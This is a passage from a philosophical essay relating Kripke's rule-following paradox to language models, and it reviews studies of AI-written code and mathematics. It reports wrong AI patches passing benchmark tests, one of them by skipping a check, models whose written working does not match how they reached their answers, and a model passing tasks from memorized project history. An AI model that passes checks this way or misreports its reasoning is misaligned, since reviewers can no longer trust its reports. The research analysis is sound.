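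In the other version, which most commentators attribute to Kripke, "Jones means plus" has some purpose other than stating a fact, as "Let's write a fugue!" does. But it still has correct and incorrect uses, and the skeptic can ask what determines them. It might be correct to say "Jones means plus" whenever Jones agrees with other people, or only when he agrees with them before the year 2100 or disagrees with them after that. Everything people have said about Jones so far fits both conditions. Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller argue on such grounds that it is incoherent to deny that there are facts about meaning while still describing how talk of meaning works.

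Allan Gibbard, who explains claims about meaning in terms of plans, replies with a comparison from ethics. If being good consists in being pleasurable, we can describe what goodness consists in without ethical terms. But the claim that goodness consists in pleasure is still an ethical claim, and may express an attitude instead of stating a fact. Gibbard thinks claims about what meaning consists in could work the same way. His reply may remove the contradiction, but it leaves open which of the two conditions governs "Jones means plus." Kripke's account therefore seems right about how people decide what to say about Jones, but it doesn't show that their criteria are more definite than the skeptic took Jones's meaning to be.

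### Practice without further analysis

John McDowell thinks Kripke should not have accepted the skeptic's conclusion. He thinks the paradox depends on assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, which leads to the regress of interpretations. A hiker who comes to a signpost usually just goes the way it points. She acts on her training, which introduced her to a custom of using signposts. Someone could describe the same training as conditioning, mentioning only sights and movements, but McDowell thinks this would leave out the custom, and with it the difference between going the right way and merely turning left.

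Miller uses McDowell's idea to answer a problem that Boghossian raised. Suppose that to follow a rule, a person must infer what it requires. For example, the rule is to give the sum and the numbers are 68 and 57, so the person infers that the answer to give is 125. Making an inference is itself following a rule, so it would require another inference, and so on forever. Miller replies that there is no extra step between accepting a rule and applying it, and that people can follow rules because they have been trained in a practice of following rules of that sort. He adds that we can describe the training and the practice only in terms that already involve meaning, and that philosophy can't explain them further.

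Kripke called a similar view, that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else explains, "desperate." He found it mysterious that a finite state of mind could cover endlessly many sums. Crispin Wright replies that this generality is a familiar feature of intentions. If a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses, her intention covers people and occasions she has never thought about. Intentions are often general in this way, but the example doesn't explain what makes it true that she has this intention rather than the intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses before 2100, which is also general.

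Philosophers who take meaning as basic can reply that it cannot be explained in terms that don't already involve meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we may still ask what makes standards of correctness possible. Verheggen offers a partial answer. She argues that to have such standards, a person must be aware that they might be mistaken, and that they can gain this awareness only by talking with another person about a world they share.

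Hannah Ginsborg tries to say more about meaning without explaining it away. On her account, to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses as appropriate, without first grasping a rule that makes them so. This adds a normative element to dispositionalism. Critics reply that her account still does not pick out one function, because the finitude problem remains even if Don takes each of his answers to be appropriate.

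Training, in McDowell's sense, is an introduction to a custom. Developers also call adjusting a model's weights to raise a score "training", but the shared name doesn't make it an introduction to a custom. A model that learned from human writing might in some sense take part in human customs, but a theory that leaves participation unanalyzed gives us no way to test this. We can still call a model's answer wrong without settling the question, just as people judge a calculator's answers by the standards of their own arithmetic even though it takes part in no customs.

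### Whether a model inherits the meaning of "+"

Some philosophers think models' words have more meaning than this comparison suggests. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with a picnic at which ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, a student, sends a text message with the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. All Luke knows of Peano comes from a single false sentence he read. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because it belongs to a history of use that leads back to Peano through other speakers.

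Suppose a model learns from the same sentence and then produces it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's lack of experience with Peano is no more of an obstacle to referring to him than Luke's is. For them, the question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They think its ordinary use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

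This account fits names better than "+" because addition, unlike Peano, can't start a causal chain. Deference to other speakers applies to "+" more easily. People who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms when they say "elm," because they defer to experts. A child who has done only small sums could likewise mean by "+" whatever adults mean by it. If a model's "+" also gets its meaning from human use, 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57 even if the model's weights have always produced 5 for large numbers.

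This would solve the finitude and error problems for the model, since its own outputs would no longer fix the standard. But the skeptic can ask the same questions about the people from whom the model inherited "+". Inheritance also doesn't answer Goodman's question about untested inputs, because a model whose "+" means plus may still output 5 for one of them.

Kripke's account of names also requires a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person from whom they learned it, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey several replies in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training data. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Harvey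 Lederman and Kyle Mahowald regard models as cultural technologies whose outputs get their meaning from the human text in the training data. They admit that their view does not explain how a model can introduce a new name, for example for part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's argument but still holds that the meaning of a model's outputs depends on its design. It argues that training uses human sentences only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy while ignoring their content. So no chain of communication connects the model to the people its names refer to. Its outputs can still be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers, just as a thermostat can display the wrong temperature although it has no intentions.

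The essay's argument against chains is weak. It relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring from a model's training objective that all it does is predict words. But the comparison with a thermostat works well for addition. If developers build a model to add, their aim gives us a reason to call 5 a mistake when the model gives it as the answer to 68 + 57.

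Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing can take the place of the speaker's intentions. They imagine Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say that Sita's statement is false, so her intention must have helped to determine what she said. If she repeats a sentence she overheard without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, the original speaker's intention settles what she said, but they think such cases are rare.

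They extend the argument to words that seem unambiguous. Any string of letters could have belonged to many languages, so something must determine which conventions apply when a person uses it. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Canada and the back of a car in Britain. They say the speaker's intention determines which variety of English the sentence belongs to. Since they think models lack such intentions, they conclude that models' outputs have no literal meaning.

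The symbol "+" is ambiguous in programs too. In Python, it adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text, so "6" + "8" gives "68." Python's type rules determine which operation a running program performs, whatever its author intended. No such rules apply when a model answers "125" directly, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the model has not asserted anything. Yet they accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from models' outputs. A reader who takes "125" as a numeral can therefore still mark it right or wrong. If their argument succeeds, the model does not mean plus, but people can still judge its answers by the standard of addition.

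### A frozen record and continuing correction

Kripke's solution relies on a community that keeps checking and correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that a model is tested only against a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for measuring performance, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases." If Jones answers 5 to 68 + 57, someone can object, he can ask why, and they can go through the sum together. They can do the same with sums that nobody has thought of yet. A benchmark that contains only numbers below 57 will never reveal this kind of error.

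A frozen record can also contain mistakes. Suppose an answer key gives 126 for 68 + 57 because of a typo. We would not say that addition has changed, or that a model that outputs 125 has failed to add. Someone would redo the sum and correct the key. The key is evidence of what the standard requires, and people who can add are able to overrule it.

Barman and colleagues are right to distinguish a benchmark from a practice of correction, but a model in use can be subject to both, as people are. Developers look at failures, add examples and train the model again, and users complain about wrong answers. A user can also correct a model during a conversation, which may change its later answers there, though this usually leaves its weights unchanged. Similarly, a driving examiner sees a learner handle only a few situations, but other drivers and the police correct the learner's driving for years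 afterward.

As Barman and colleagues also note, a practice determines which answers count as correct but doesn't show what ability produces them. A thousand corrections might teach a model to add, or they might only move the point where its answers stop matching addition beyond the numbers that people have checked.

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) put Wittgenstein's later philosophy to more practical use in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, building a framework for aligning AI systems with human goals. They argue that successful alignment techniques already fit this framework, and that it can make those techniques more specific and suggest new ones. The fit supports the framework only modestly, since the same techniques may fit other accounts of learning equally well.

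### The specification as a norm

Software developers often have a written standard, a specification that describes what a program is supposed to do and can cover inputs that no test includes. Turner, in *Computational Intention*, discusses a program called Euclid, meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. People give the definition of greatest common divisor what Turner calls "normative governance" over the program, so if Euclid returns 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, the program is wrong.

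The definition has this authority only because of how people use it. Suppose an engineer found an unfamiliar machine, watched it run and wrote down the same definition as a guess about what it computes. If the machine then returned 3 for 12 and 18, the engineer would have to revise the guess. The definition and the outputs are the same in both cases, but only Euclid's author used the definition as a specification.

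Turner also distinguishes two ways of checking a program. Someone might prove mathematically that the program, as an abstract object, meets its specification, but checking that a physical device running it does so requires experiments. Similarly, for a model that answers sums, it is a mathematical question whether every entry in its table of inputs and outputs gives the correct sum, and an empirical question whether the chips in a data center produce those outputs.

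The quus version of add always carries out its own instructions, so it malfunctions only by an outside standard, such as a specification that requires the sum of any two non-negative whole numbers. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue more generally that the abstraction we use to analyze software crucially affects whether it can malfunction in the same way as other artifacts.

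Turner thinks programs must have purposes, but Rapaport (2019) disagrees in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*. If Rapaport is right, nothing is wrong with the quus program until someone wants to use it for adding. That fits the idea of an outside standard rather well, since the purpose then belongs to the program's users.

A specification must have a meaning before it can set a standard. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, says that the "naked strings" of a programming language do not determine when a program is correct, because the language's constructs need meanings too. Kripke's skeptic can likewise give the word "sum" in a specification a quus-like reading, as with "count" in the marble procedure. The specification can therefore set a standard for people who already know how to read it, as a signpost can for McDowell's hiker, but without them it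 is no answer to the skeptic.

Developers rarely have to worry about quus-like readings, but they do have trouble with specifications. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, find no generally agreed meaning of the term that survives close scrutiny. A program can also meet its specification and still fail the people who need it. *Engineering and Software Engineering* argues that most failures in software development probably have causes other than a program not satisfying a formal specification.

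### Millikan's hoverflies

Ruth Millikan places the standard in a system's history of selection, so nobody has to write it down. Her example in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990) is a male hoverfly that sees a female fly past and sets off to catch her. She would be gone by the time he reached the place where he saw her, so he has to fly a course that meets hers. In Millikan's description, he should turn away from her by 180 degrees minus about one-tenth of the speed at which her image crosses his eye, measured in degrees per second. If the image moves at 300 degrees per second, he should turn 180 − 30 = 150 degrees away from her.

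Hoverflies don't know this rule, but in the past, males that turned in accordance with it caught females and had offspring, which inherited whatever neural mechanism produced the turns. Millikan concludes that the mechanism's biological purpose is to produce turns that follow the rule, so her standard can differ from a hoverfly's dispositions. If a male has damaged eyes and always turns 120 degrees when he should turn 150, he is wrong every time, because his turns are not the kind that helped his ancestors reproduce.

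We can give hoverflies a version of quus. Suppose that no ancestor ever saw an image moving at between 500 and 501 degrees per second. Their turns then fit both the original rule and a rival rule that differs only in that the male stays where he is at those speeds. Millikan answers that the purpose depends on what explains the ancestors' success. They caught females because their turns stood in a certain relation to the speed of the image. The exception never helped any of them, so it is not part of what selection favored.

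This is a good answer for hoverflies, partly because the geometry of flight is the same at every speed. A male that stayed put at 500 degrees per second would miss the female. But the skeptic can ask why the explanation should cover all speeds when the ancestors' success depended only on the speeds they met. "They turned correctly at the speeds they met" also explains that success, and it does not apply to 500 degrees per second. Millikan can reply that the general relation is the better explanation, but a preference for general explanations looks much like Lewis's preference for natural properties.

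Millière and Buckner point out that training is also a kind of selection, and they use this to explain how a model's internal states could misrepresent the world. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if evolution selected the state because it helped frogs respond to flies, the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. Training could give a model's internal states functions in a similar way. Millière and Buckner note that predicting the next word does not obviously select for functions that concern the world outside text, but they report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can.

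Suppose that training rewarded a model only for correct sums of numbers below 57, so that a model computing plus and a model computing quus would have received the same rewards. If the history consists only of outputs and rewards, both models were rewarded because their outputs matched the answer key, and this history does not favor plus. Millikan could say that the tendency to output 5 for larger numbers has no purpose because it was never rewarded, but neither was the tendency to output 125 for 68 + 57.

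A fuller training history favors plus. The key listed 110 for 55 + 55 because someone had added the numbers, and the same person would have entered 125 for 68 + 57. The developers chose the key because they wanted a model that adds. But these facts depend on what people meant and wanted, which Kripke's skeptic also questions.

If the short history alone sets the standard, mistakes in the answer key also count as correct. If the key wrongly gives 111 for 55 + 55, training rewards the model for 111, and producing 111 becomes part of what the model was selected for. The hoverfly's case has no close parallel, because males don't reproduce by matching an answer key that could contain mistakes. To call 111 an error, we have to appeal to the developers' reason for giving the rewards.

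### When the standards disagree about a sum

Suppose a company has a model write add(a, b) for an invoicing system that stores amounts in cents. The inputs are signed 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. The written specification requires an error message if the sum is outside the 32-bit range (overflow). A developer made the tests by running an old Java program, in which overflow wraps around to the other end of the range, so one test requires −2,147,483,648 for 2,147,483,647 + 1. The users expect the ordinary sum, 2,147,483,648. Three programs, one matching the specification, one the tests and one the users' expectations, would give the same answers when the sum is within range but different answers for 2,147,483,647 + 1.

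| Response to 2,147,483,647 + 1 | Passes the tests | Meets the specification | Matches users' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2,147,483,648 | yes | no | no |
| error message | no | yes | no |
| 2,147,483,648 | no | no | yes |

The sums of exactly a quarter of all pairs of 32-bit numbers overflow, so randomly chosen inputs would reveal the disagreement almost at once. Tests based on ordinary invoices might never reveal it, because the total would have to exceed $21,474,836.47 to overflow.

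If the community sets the standard, we have to ask which community. Java programmers, unlike accountants, are used to wraparound, although the two groups agree about every small sum. If a customer receives an invoice for minus $21 million, someone will complain, and the developers will either change the program or explain why they won't. George Wilson, who gives his own reading of the skeptical solution, suggests that what people mean by an expression gets settled only over time. On that view, there may have been no fact about what "add" required on overflow until people had to deal with a case.

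The specification determines the answer in advance, but only because its author thought about overflow. If it required only that add return "the sum of a and b as a 32-bit integer," no program could satisfy it for 2,147,483,647 + 1, since that sum is not a 32-bit integer. A Java programmer might take it to allow wraparound, while a mathematician might call it defective, and nothing in the wording would show which of them was right.

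The training history supports whichever program earned the reward. If training included the wraparound test, it selected for a program that wraps around. Without that test, all three programs would have earned the same reward, and the history would single one out only if it included what the developers wanted.

The developers should probably correct the test, because it requires wraparound only by accident, while the specification records a decision. They might later change the specification if the errors keep blocking legitimate invoices. They should not simply adopt the users' expectation, because other parts of the system may be unable to store a number that large. The rewards are the weakest basis for deciding which response is correct, but they may be the best guide to which program the model will write.

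## How often wrong programs and unsound reasoning pass the checks

A test suite made from ordinary invoices would accept all three versions of the company's add function, although they handle overflow differently. Researchers have measured how often wrong programs written by models pass their tests in this way. They call a wrong program that passes its tests a false positive, and a correct program that fails them a false negative. To count either kind, they need a better check than the original tests, such as a much larger test suite or an expert who reads the code.

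### Contest problems and short functions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that solves programming-contest problems and gives an early measurement. The researchers estimated that 62% of the solutions that passed the tests first collected for their data set, CodeContests, were wrong. They then made more tests by altering the existing inputs, stopping at 200 new tests or 10 hours of computing time per problem. Together with some data filtering, this cut the rate to 4%.

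For many problems, the improved tests still accepted programs that gave the right answers too slowly. These programs compute the intended function, but their algorithms are too slow for the contest, as insertion sort might be for a very long list.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many programs a model generates. The AlphaCode researchers note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the rate, since each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass the checks. The same effect weakened the statistical limit on failures when training selected a program from many candidates.

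Another widely used benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short programming tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests and caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had missed. A version 47 times smaller was about as effective. It has only about 1.7 times as many tests as the original HumanEval (80 / 47), so most of the improvement came from choosing better inputs.

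### Patches that pass SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and an issue (a description of a bug or missing feature) and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests from when the project's developers fixed the issue, and their fix serves as the reference patch. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers remove tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, and published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

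Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the project's other tests. These exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%.

They then had a language model compare each patch with the reference patch and write tests that would pass with one and fail with the other. To exclude tests with unstable results, they ran each one 20 times with both patches. They found that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference patches. The true share may be higher, because they used a small model and tested at most ten functions for each task.

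A patch that differs from the reference patch is not always wrong. The two might differ only on an input that nobody should enter, for example. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 6 fixed it for only some inputs. They estimate from this sample that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. If the uncertain patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

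The 51 uncertain patches pose a different problem from the 22 wrong ones. For each, the researchers had a test on which the two programs behaved differently, but they could not tell whether the model's patch was acceptable. They say many issue descriptions are underspecified. In such cases, running the programs on more inputs would reveal more differences without showing which behavior was correct, just as testing more sums would not have settled how the invoicing company should handle overflow.

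### An imaginary point

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy can create a point in the plane from two coordinates, and it should report an error if either coordinate is imaginary. Users can switch evaluation off to leave expressions unsimplified. With evaluation off, SymPy reported this error even for the point (1, 2), whose coordinates are real, because the function that finds a number's imaginary part returned a result that Python counted as true, whatever the number was.

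The developers' patch checks whether the imaginary part is definitely different from zero. The patch from CodeStory, one of the three tools, skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The table shows each version's result, where *i* is the imaginary unit.

| Coordinates | Evaluation | Before the fix | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | on | point | point | point |
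| 1, 2 | off | error | point | point |
| *i*, 1 | on | error | error | error |
| *i*, 1 | off | error | point | error |

CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests, so they can't have required an error in the last row. Wang and colleagues exposed the patch's mistake with a generated test that tried to create the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off.

CodeStory's patch resembles quus because it does the right thing under one condition and something else otherwise. But it is also a familiar kind of bug, since skipping a check is an easy way to remove an unwanted error message. Anyone who noticed the skipped check would know which input to test next.

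### Stronger tests and human reviewers

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to add tests to SWE-bench automatically. The method first finds code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run, and writes tests for it. It then generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests and writes new tests to reject them, much as Bergadano and Gunetti's generator used rival programs to choose inputs.

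*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. That falls between the 11% and 31% from Wang and colleagues' sample, though the studies used different patches and tests. The SWE-ABS researchers found problems with the added tests for 53 of 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before calculating the 20% figure. Some of the rejected patches may still have been correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that tests written with the help of a reference patch may reject other valid solutions.

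For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a full score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

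The maintainers also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, and such patches can still compute the intended function, so this figure is not an estimate of how often passing programs are wrong. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

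The 68% figure matters for Kripke's appeal to a community because it shows that maintainers agree about patches much less than people agree about sums. The maintainers often disagreed about matters of taste, but their decisions would still be a rather inconsistent standard for judging a program.

### Correct sums with wrong working

A model can pass a mathematics test by matching the answer key even if its working is wrong. Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for ordinary column-by-column addition, in which the last digit of each number is removed once it has been added, and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its recorded steps were correct for only 24 of those 90.

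For 55,900 + 40,560, the model gave the correct answer, 96,460. Its working went as follows.

| Step | Digits to add | Correct output so far | Qwen3-32B's output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 + 6 | 60 | 00 |
| 3 | 9 + 5 | 460 | 000 |
| 4 | 5 + 0, plus a carry of 1 | 6460 | 0000 |
| 5 | 5 + 4 | 96460 | 00000 |

The model then wrote an unnecessary extra step with a carry of 1. Following its steps to the end would have given 100,000.

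Across 1,000 addition problems with numbers of up to 50 digits, Qwen3-32B got 594 sums right, but only 28 of those answers matched the result of its own recorded steps. It removed the last digits correctly almost every time, but its carries were right in only 49.4% of steps and its output digits in only 14.2%. Always writing the same carry would have been right about as often as the model's carries were.

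A model could not get 90 of 100 five-digit sums right by luck, so it must have found most of its answers in some way other than the steps it wrote down. We can therefore learn little about its algorithm from those steps. This does not show that it was computing a rival function, since its outputs matched addition on those 90 problems. Likewise, a person who is good at mental arithmetic might fill in an unfamiliar form badly and still give the right sum.

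Wrong steps are still a problem for training. If a checker rewards the answer 96,460 without checking the steps, training makes the whole response more probable, including the wrong steps. Such steps may later mislead a user who relies on them to understand or check an answer.

Barman and colleagues also gave models 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, such as whether three points lie on a line. Each problem stated the rule to apply and asked for the calculation. They then checked the calculation behind every correct answer. These are the results for four of the ten models.

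| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with a sound calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |

Luck explains the correct answers much better here than it did for the sums, because half the answers were "yes" and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Some of the correct answers that lacked a sound calculation contained no mistake but showed too little working or none. Almost all of Qwen3-32B's correct answers came with sound calculations, even though its recorded steps for addition were mostly wrong. Whether a model's working supports its answer can therefore vary greatly between tasks.

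Models can also differ in ways that their final answers don't show. On 214 school word problems, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% when they solved the problems directly. In another test, they had to write a general formula for a related problem and then apply it to the numbers in the original one. Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 72.0%.

Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the problems and applied it correctly to 181 of them. When the researchers increased the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, it answered only 90 of the 191 correctly.

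### Tests and answer keys that are wrong

The checks described so far were too weak, but a check can also require the wrong thing. A model trained on such a check may learn to do something nobody wanted, as with the answer key that gave 111 for 55 + 55.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

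OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are already about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research institute, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. The audit suggests this was too low, unless the two organizations were counting different kinds of flaw. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found valid patches for only one of 27 issues.

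Models can pass even unfair tests if they have seen the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing a test this way shows that a model has memorized details of the project's history, but not that it could have worked out the fix from the task description.

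OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents' review identified weak tests as the problem in 4.1%.

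Models had meanwhile reached a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests can't account for all of these passes, so the model must also have met some requirements that were too strict, unstated or misleading, either by luck or because it had seen the code.

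Answer keys in mathematics have similar problems. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. A model gets a point only if its final answer is correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrections and 12 removals, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

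Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher across the board on the corrected problems but ranked similarly. The errors seem to have lowered most models' scores about equally, so the old version was better for comparing models than for measuring how many problems they could solve. The update also shows that a benchmark need not remain the "frozen record" that Barman and colleagues describe.

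### Ordinary bugs and quus

In code, at least, models write programs that pass the tests but compute a different function from the intended one, and they do so often enough to change benchmark scores noticeably. The skeptic's logical point doesn't depend on how common these programs are. Most of them contain ordinary bugs, such as incomplete fixes or changes that break something else.

In the refund table, every way of filling the untested rows counted equally. If models' programs were spread over all possible functions in the same way, almost every passing program would be wrong until the tests had covered nearly every input. Contest problems usually have far too many inputs to test that thoroughly. Yet adding at most 200 tests per problem, along with some filtering, cut the false-positive rate in CodeContests from 62% to 4%. Models' programs must therefore come from a much narrower range,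 in which a wrong program usually fails on inputs that a tester can find. Mutation testing relies on a similar assumption about human programmers.

The low rates include only the mistakes that researchers found. A program that fails only on inputs above some enormous cutoff could pass every generated test and be counted as correct. A careful reader of the code might notice the cutoff, and a proof could cover all inputs, but neither check is available in the same way when a model answers sums directly.

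These measurements could not support Kripke's further claim, that no fact determines which function someone meant, because every study assumed some standard in order to count mistakes. Wang and colleagues called CodeStory's patch wrong because they took SymPy's developers to mean that a point should never have imaginary coordinates. A skeptic could suggest that the developers had always meant "never, unless evaluation is off," and that nothing they had done before the issue came up ruled this out. If the developers denied this, the skeptic would ask what made their denial true. The skeptic could ask the same question even if every patch that passed the tests had matched the reference patch exactly.

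## Whether neural inductive biases select one rule

The wrong programs that models write mostly contain ordinary bugs, so something must keep models away from nearly all of the other functions that would pass the same tests. Part of the explanation is inductive bias, which any learner needs in addition to its data. This bias could leave only one function or just narrow the range, and it might favor a function other than the one the developers wanted.

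### A bias toward simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias of neural networks on a task small enough to count every possible function. Each input consists of seven yes/no facts, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible yes/no functions. They gave an untrained network random weights, recorded its 128 answers, and repeated this 100 million times. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Some functions appeared many times, and these were simple.

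They wrote each function's answers as a string of 128 zeros and ones and used a compression method to estimate the string's complexity, K. The more a string repeats itself, the lower its K, so a string of 128 zeros scores low and a haphazard one scores high. The chance that a random network computed a given function fell roughly as 2^−K, so each extra point of complexity roughly halved it.

They then trained networks on 64 of the rows until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training rows, and a learner that picks one of them at random, with equal chances, gets half of the test rows right on average. The networks did far better than that when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

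Earlier researchers had also found a bias toward simple functions, but they could not change its strength, so the networks might have succeeded because of some other property. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks whose units apply the tanh function by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. These networks did much worse on simple targets. Widening the range also made networks worse at classifying handwritten digits and small photographs, though no one can calculate the bias exactly for tasks that large.

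This is good evidence that the bias helps networks generalize, but it does not show that the bias selects a single function. From 1,000 random starting points, the networks reached many different functions that fit the same 64 rows. With the stronger bias, the function they reached most often was usually simpler than the target, so the bias could lead a network to learn a function that is too simple. The networks were also small, with ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues think that the recent progress of models like GPT-4 probably also depends on other biases that come from the training algorithm.

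A bias toward simple functions helps only if the target functions are simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is more likely to be a shortcut, which relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. It recommends a bias against such solutions for hard problems.

### The simplest fit can be wrong on every unseen input

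Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied a more specific bias, from which one can predict which function a network will learn. They write each yes-or-no input as 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is then a sum of products of inputs, each product multiplied by a constant. The function's degree is the largest number of inputs in any one product. For example, x₁·x₂ has degree 2 and x₁ has degree 1.

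Suppose the target is x₁·x₂, but x₂ is 1 in every training example. The function x₁ fits all the training data and has lower degree.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training | Target, x₁·x₂ | Lowest-degree fit, x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −1 |

In this case the bias selects one function, the lowest-degree fit, which is wrong on every unseen input. Random guessing would be right half the time.

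The same thing can happen with a more familiar rule. Suppose three people vote, the target is the majority's choice, and the first two never both vote no in the training data. The lowest-degree fit is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2, which gives the right result for every combination in the data. If the first two vote no and the third votes yes, the formula gives (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 1, so the motion passes even though two of the three people voted no.

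Abbe and colleagues proved that certain simple networks learn the lowest-degree fit, or come very close to it. In one kind, the first layer keeps its random weights, and training changes only the weights that combine its outputs. Products of many inputs are only weakly represented in that first layer, so the network needs large weights to use them. When the trained weights start at zero, training finds the fit with the smallest weights, which includes products of many inputs only where the data require them.

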